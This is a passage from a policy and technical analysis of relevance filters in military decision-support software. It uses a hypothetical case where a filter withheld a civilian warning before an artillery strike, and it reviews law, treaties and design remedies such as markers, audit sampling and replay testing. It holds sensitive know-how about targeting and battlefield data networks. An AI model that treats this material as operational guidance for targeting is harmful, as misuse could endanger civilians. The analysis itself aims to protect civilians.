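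The pump house case seems to support this view, because 20 people died and perhaps nobody committed a crime. But Rendulic destroyed much of a province and was acquitted of that charge, and no software was involved. The law deliberately leaves some honest mistakes unpunished. The filter was also predictable, since a person had written the distance rule and one test with an artillery battery would have revealed the problem. The argument for a gap is stronger when a trained model produces a score that nobody can explain. Even a simple rule, however, can spread one honest mistake to every battery in the division.

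A third group would place more duties on people who act before the battle. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher, has argued that states should include decision-support software in their legal reviews of new weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that most of the debate has focused on autonomous weapons and much less on software that helps people choose targets. That software can affect every stage from setting objectives to assessing the damage. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, examines the software's effect on the "reasonable commander", the imaginary officer against whom lawyers measure decisions about proportionality.

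The case for early duties is strongest for relevance filters. Someone reviewing the software in peacetime could have asked what point it measured distance from and had a week to find out, while the officer at 14:12 had no reason to ask. A duty to review settings would also apply whether or not anyone later died, so an army could enforce it before the first mistake.

Early duties have their own weaknesses. Courts rarely deal with procurement officials, armies usually keep their reviews secret, and settings can change long after a review. A commander might also use a successful review as an excuse not to check. Early duties would therefore work best alongside the firing officer's duty to search when time allows. They would also make that duty fairer, because the officer would at least have software that someone had tested for the job.

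### Weapons rules and software that only selects

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include those with software that finds possible targets or ranks them for an operator.

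A relevance filter built into a weapon could therefore fall under the directive. A filter in a general data layer like NGC2's probably does not, even if it supplies everything an artillery officer sees, because the directive covers only weapon systems. Whether the directive covers a piece of code could depend on where the army installs it. Even if the directive applies, software that only helps a person select targets would normally not need the special approval from senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

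Legal reviews may also cover filters. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. A filter might be part of a method because it affects how people use weapons, even though it is not a weapon itself. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (11 April 2025) takes this position and recommends that states review decision-support software whenever it forms part of the process in which they expect to use a weapon. It also recommends that reviewers consider how people behave with the software, including automation bias, and repeat the review whenever a change alters what the software does or its effects.

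Strictly applied, that could require a legal review every time someone raises a threshold during a battle, which would be impossible. More practically, reviewers could approve a range of settings in advance. For example, they might allow thresholds between 3 and 6 for ordinary reports but forbid any threshold for reports of civilians near a target.

The Red Cross made 16 recommendations on decision-support systems, and several apply to the pump house. Developers should test the software with realistic civilian behaviour and tell users the limits of those tests. Armies should train users to recognise automation bias, and should slow down some decisions to leave time for thought. After using the software, they should examine how it affected civilians and suspend it if they find a serious problem. The Red Cross also wants states to design software specifically to protect civilians, such as tools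 that warn troops when civilians are nearby.

One recommendation is that users should never rely on the software alone, and should check its output against all other reasonably available intelligence. This is hard to do if reports from the drone, the patrol and the civilian liaison team all reach the battery through the same filter, because the officer can't find out what the filter removed by comparing them. The officer needs at least one route to the information that bypasses the filter.

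These recommendations also may not cover every filter. The Red Cross describes decision-support systems as tools that present analyses, recommendations and predictions, but a filter may present only the reports it lets through. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it says that an autonomous weapon's error harms people directly, whereas a decision-support system's error does harm only if a user acts on a flawed recommendation. At the pump house, the mortar was real and the harm came from a missing fact, not from a flawed recommendation.

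Campaigners' proposals can have the same limit. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, wants states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until there are international rules. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* describes the systems concerned as those that generate, identify or recommend targets. Even with that pause in place, a drone operator could have found the mortar, and the filter would still have withheld the warning.

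### What states had agreed by late 2026

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, not just weapons. It calls for legal reviews and for training to help people who use or approve these systems avoid automation bias. It is the closest that many governments have come to a common position on software such as relevance filters, but it is not legally binding.

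In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a broad resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The five states against were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution set up informal talks, held in Geneva in June 2026, but created no rules for decision-support software. The size of the majority is weak evidence of how armies will behave, because two of the countries that voted against, the United States and Israel, have used such software extensively in recent wars.

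The disagreement continued in October. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that Pakistan told a General Assembly committee that armies were already using AI to identify targets, and that doing so without human control was dangerous. The United States said that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence". Supporters of international rules plan to meet again in Nairobi in April 2027, at the next summit on responsible military AI.

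Negotiators have spent much longer on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on them by 2028, but not to make it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a stronger text. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

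Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover a relevance filter, because a filter does not attack anything. Such a treaty would then miss a growing part of the problem. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) finds that armies now use decision-support systems mainly before the use of force, to plan attacks and choose targets, and afterwards to assess the results.

ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that in October UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was opening an international forum on military AI and consulting defence and software companies on guidelines for responsible behaviour. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that companies' design decisions help to determine whether armies can use the technology lawfully. The guidelines will be voluntary. They could lead a vendor to test its distance rule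 with an artillery battery before selling the software, but they would not enable the families of the people in the pump house to sue anyone.

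## Can people see and challenge what was withheld?

The artillery officer in the pump house case had seven minutes and a searchable store, but no sign that there was anything to search for. Designers can provide such a sign, or arrange for someone else to check the filter before or after the battle. Most of these remedies need little radio capacity, but they take up more of the user's attention, so putting all of them on one screen would defeat the purpose of filtering.

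### Dimming, markers and counts

The least drastic remedy is to dim an item instead of deleting it. In the Navy decluttering experiment, dimming made users faster and still let them check the faint symbols. However, it saves no network capacity, because the device still has to receive the item.

A filter can get much of the same benefit by sending a small marker in place of the report. A marker with a position, a time and a type might take 160 bits. At its strictest setting, DSPro withheld 402 sensor reports from each soldier. Markers for all of them would total about 64,000 bits, which a one-megabit channel carries in less than a tenth of a second, compared with 40 seconds for a single five-megabyte photograph. The convoy commander would see a grey dot beside the bridge and could ask for the photograph of the truck. Markers save much less for tracks, because a track is already little more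 than a position, a time and a type.

Four hundred grey dots would crowd the map, and a count would take up less space. The screen might show "402 withheld: 310 from drones, 91 from ground sensors, 1 from the civilian liaison team". The total is almost useless, since even a filter that works well withholds hundreds of reports. The breakdown is more helpful, because an officer about to fire would probably open the one report from the liaison team.

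An empty area on the map can mean that no reports exist, that the filter withheld them, or that the device has lost contact with the source. A good count of withheld reports would distinguish between these cases. But it would have to leave out reports that the recipient is not cleared to know about, so a count of zero would not prove that nothing is missing.

### What the filter was working from

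If a filter has the wrong route for a convoy, the line "using your route from 09:40" would let the commander spot the error without opening any withheld reports. The best evidence for this kind of display comes from *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (Rovira, Cross and colleagues, 2014), in which 17 people reassigned surveillance assets at short notice in a simulation. They worked by hand, with software that recommended a plan, or with software that also displayed the mission factors behind its recommendation. The software was reliable 80% of the time.

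When the software was right, people achieved better surveillance coverage with it than by hand. They did worse when the software could be wrong, but the contextual display recovered some of the loss. The study was small, and participants could see the recommendation they had to judge, whereas a filter's user can't see a withheld report. The study is still relevant because filters share the weakness that the display addressed. Sensible rules give bad results when the data behind them is wrong.

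The display can be compact. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a search task in which an arrow suggests where a target is on an overhead image. A small window shows how many sensors the arrow relies on, how old their data is, or both. Participants can instead ask a human commander, whose arrows are always right but take five seconds longer.

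Designers can also attach a reason to each selection. Software that uses a weighted sum can give the exact reason because it has a score for every criterion. At the pump house, the label "withheld: 15 km from you" beside a report of 40 civilians near the target would have shown any reader that the distance rule was faulty. A trained model has no such scores, and a language model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result.

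Reasons do not always help, even when people read them. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to identify a hostile ship and what it was doing. Their response times showed that they processed the machine's reasoning, but they were no more accurate with it. They may have needed little help, since those who picked the right ship identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, or reading the reasons may have competed with remembering the ships' earlier moves. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) warns that explaining an algorithm after the fact may not help with real-time decisions, and cites earlier work in which information about the situation did help.

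Reasons also take time to read. A soldier who received 108 reports and spent three seconds reading the reason for each would lose more than five minutes. It makes more sense to show reasons on request, and mainly for withheld reports, because a soldier can judge a delivered report by reading it.

### Asking for the rest

A recipient who can search the shared store can get around the relevance filter. The common data baseline that the U.S. Army chose for NGC2 includes registries of data and services, which should make it easier to find out what exists. A request uses almost no capacity, but the answer may use a lot.

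People search only when they suspect something, so software could search on their behalf before dangerous decisions. When an officer enters a target, the software could retrieve every report from within 500 metres of that point, whatever its relevance score. At the pump house, this search would have found the liaison team's report with minutes to spare. In a city, it might return 200 reports, and the software would have to rank those about civilians and friendly troops first. That ranking would be another filter, but its job would be much narrower and easier to test.

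### Messages that no filter may stop

An army can also exempt some messages from relevance scoring, such as warnings about civilians or friendly troops near a target. The software for this is simple. In a system where some rules override others, like the one Bunch and colleagues built, an exemption would be a rule at the top of the list.

The exempt class is hard to keep small. By the 2010 estimate, a brigade handles 170,000 reports an hour. If 1% were exempt and went to everyone, each recipient would get one every two seconds. People would also learn to label ordinary messages as exempt to get them through. A narrower rule might send a warning only to units about to fire near the place it describes. That rule would still miss a report that said "pump house occupied" without the label "civilians".

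Information exempt from relevance scoring is still subject to secrecy rules. If the friendly troops are on a secret patrol, the software could send a no-fire zone instead of their position, as KAoS could.

An exempt message can still get stuck in a queue or fail to cross a jammed link, so the sender needs to know whether it arrived. A 2000 Air Land Sea Application Center manual describes the Link 16 messages that hand a fighter over from one controller to another. They require both an automatic receipt and a "will comply" reply, and the terminal sends them repeatedly to improve the chance of reception. Warnings about civilians could work the same way. If no reply came within a minute, the software would prompt the sender to use voice radio. An automatic receipt alone would not be enough, because it shows only that a device has the message.

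### When someone changes the settings

A wrong setting can hide information without producing an error. Northrop Grumman's guide *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* gives an example from Link 11, an older naval data link. If an operator enters another unit's number incorrectly, none of that unit's tracks appear, even though its signal is strong and its data is good. Operators also enter filter settings by hand. An alarm usually warns them when navigation data fails, but nothing warns them of an inaccurate entry.

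A useful notice would describe the effect of a change rather than the change itself. "Threshold raised from 5 to 6" means little to a company commander, who would have something specific to object to if the notice said "Yesterday this setting would have withheld 40 of the reports you received, including three from patrols." The software could calculate this by rescoring the previous day's reports.

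Notices about settings can easily become a nuisance. *Supporting dynamic change detection* tested CHEX, a tool that helps people notice changes on a display. It worked when noticing changes was the only task, but not when participants had several tasks at once, as people in a command post do. Barnett and Ross's map alerts did not reliably improve awareness either. Notices about settings should therefore go first to someone whose job is to check them, and reach a commander during an attack only if the change affects that attack.

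The number of notices should be manageable. If each of the 40 applications in the 4th Division's system changed once every three weeks, the checker would get about two notices a day. Northrop Grumman's guide recommends that two people load and cross-check Link 11's encryption keys because a mistake would stop the exchange of data. An army could require the same two-person check for filter settings.

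Headquarters also need to know which filter settings each unit is using. Link 16 terminals already include their status (active, inactive or limited) in their routine position messages. A filter could add a 16-bit version number, which can distinguish 65,536 configurations. A battalion could then see when two of its companies were using different rules.

### How many withheld reports someone has to read

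None of these remedies reveals how often the filter is wrong. For that, someone has to read a random sample of what it withheld. If 0.5% of withheld reports matter, the chance that a sample of n reports contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or about 600. At ten seconds a report, the review would take 100 minutes.

A brigade can do that once a week, but a platoon in combat cannot. That number is also enough only if the reviewer recognises every important report. A reviewer who recognises only 70% of them would need to read about 855 reports. The DAIDS test showed that judging someone else's needs is difficult, so reviewers have to know where the recipient was and what the recipient was trying to do.

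If reviewers read 600 withheld reports and found none that mattered, that would suggest that no more than about 0.5% of the withheld reports mattered. That could still mean 12 important tracks among the 2,448 that DSPro withheld from each recipient, so the result would not show that the filter was safe. Comparing settings takes far more reading. Reviewers would need to read about 4,700 withheld reports under each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new setting had doubled the rate of important reports from 0.5% to 1%.

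Reviewers can save time by concentrating on reports that scored just below the threshold. In the earlier hypothetical table, the 500 tracks just below the threshold contained seven of the 12 misses, a rate of 1.4%. At that rate, reviewing about 210 reports is enough for a 95% chance of finding a miss. But some of the sample should come from the lowest-scoring reports, because a report of soldiers beating prisoners might be among them.

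Reviewers could also rate the withheld reports they read. A filter that learns from ratings would then get feedback on the reports it withheld, which it otherwise lacks, without sending trial messages to soldiers in combat.

### Replaying an exercise

An army can find many of a filter's mistakes before anyone depends on it by running the filter on a recorded exercise. The recording has to include every report, even those that never left a sensor or a soldier's device, along with each unit's position, orders and radio connections. People who know how the exercise ended should then mark the reports each unit needed before they see the filter's choices, which might influence theirs.

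The testers next feed the reports to the filter in their original order, with the original delays and broken links, because a filter that does well with a convoy's true route may do badly with the route information it would have had at the time. They count the important reports that the filter withheld, separately for each type of unit and report. The pump house filter might have passed 98% of important reports overall and still withheld every warning to artillery about civilians near the target.

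Important events are rare, so one exercise provides few of them to test a filter on. A filter that lets through all 60 important reports in a recording could still have a true miss rate of almost 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 important reports with no misses. They can add invented reports, but the software may recognise these more easily than real ones. They should also withhold some recordings from the developers, who might otherwise tune the filter to the test.

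Replaying a recorded exercise through the filter can measure which reports get through, but the people in the recording cannot react to them. If the filter passes a warning that a convoy did not receive in the original exercise, the recorded convoy still drives into the ambush. Testing whether people make better decisions with the filter requires a live comparison between staffs.

Replay can also show what changed when a company retrains a model, and it costs no radio capacity and no soldier's attention.

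### Recording what each person saw

A log of what the filter sent and withheld should also show what reached a device and what appeared on its screen, because the user might have switched off a map layer. Even a complete log can't prove that anyone looked at the screen.

Such logs can become very large. Suppose a brigade's filter scores 170,000 reports an hour for each of 1,000 devices and uses 64 bytes to record each result. An hour's log would fill about 11 gigabytes and take a full day to send over a one-megabit-per-second channel. A better design would store each report once, along with the changes in user context and the version of the rules, so investigators could recalculate the scores later. If the filter used a trained model, they would also need an exact copy of the model as it was that day. Each device would have to record what its screen showed and upload that record when it had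 a good connection.

The early NGC2 prototype lacked even basic activity logs. Such logs alone would not be enough to reveal what was withheld, because a record that an officer opened the map at 14:05 does not show what was missing from it.

With a log, the firing officer could prove that the warning never arrived, but the commander might have to explain why the settings had not changed after an earlier mistake. An enemy who captured a device could learn from its log what the unit knew, so the log needs encryption. Logs help only after the first mistake unless someone reviews them routinely.

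### Facts that people can trace

The Army War College team, whose proposal War Room (2026) published in October, argues that staff officers under time pressure make arbitrary choices about what to include, and that commanders then receive polished products that hide those choices. The team proposes fact-retrieving software, which it calls axiomatic AI, that would draw on doctrine, technical manuals, logistics databases and the unit's own maps and intelligence.

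If a planning document listed a bridge's capacity as 40 tonnes, an officer could trace the figure to an engineer's survey and see that the survey was three years old, which would make the figure much easier to challenge. Formal queries could also help prevent some omissions. A query for all reports within 500 metres of a target should return every matching entry in the database, while a language model's summary might leave one out. The result would still depend on correct labels and on whoever decided which sources to trust.

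The proposal remains a concept. The team says that even the most advanced language models it tested invented facts and mixed doctrine with commentary, but its article gives no error rates. An anonymous commenter below the article claims that a working version invented no facts and cut administrative work by 33%, but provides no verifiable data. The team hopes to test the idea with Onebrief, a planning-software company already involved in NGC2. The team says NGC2's work on such architectures currently focuses on targeting rather than planning.

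### On a jammed network

Many of these remedies depend on the link that the enemy is trying to cut.

| Remedy | When the recipient's link is down |
|---|---|
| Dimming | Works for items already on the device |
| Markers and counts | Stay on the screen but go out of date |
| Asking for the rest | Fails, except for copies on the device or within radio range |
| Reasons | Work for items that the device scored itself |
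| Messages that no filter may stop | Fail, but the sender can see that no reply has come |
| Notices of changed settings | Fail for changes made elsewhere |
| Random samples | Have to wait for the link, unless the reviewer is at the source |
| Logs | Work if each device keeps its own |

The worst case is a report that never leaves its source. If software on a drone withholds an image and the enemy then shoots down the drone, nobody can request the image, sample it or find it in a log. Sending a 160-bit marker as soon as the drone takes the image would at least leave a record that the image existed. The software should also select images for the random sample as it scores them and protect the selected images from deletion, because the drone may overwrite the rest before anyone reviews them.

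Local copies also help users find what was withheld. DSPro's devices sometimes stored reports that their users had not needed, and searching these hidden reports would not require a network link.

Among current programmes, NGC2 offers the clearest example of these remedies, because its registries and shared store should let people look for what they did not receive. The Army does not appear to have announced random reviews of withheld reports, classes of message exempt from filtering, or logs of what each screen showed. Its public case for NGC2 is mostly about speed. In July 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that the side that can find a target, process the data and strike fastest wins, according to DVIDS's *Army leaders*. By that measure, a pause to search for civilians looks like a disadvantage, unless the Army also counts the warnings its units miss.

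The Army still has time to add these checks for some units. III Armored Corps is the first to replace an older network with NGC2 under the Army's consolidated fielding process, Lawrence reports, but it does not yet have the data layer. The Army could test the corps's filters on recordings from the Ivy Mass and Mojave exercises before its soldiers rely on them, if someone kept the reports that were never delivered.
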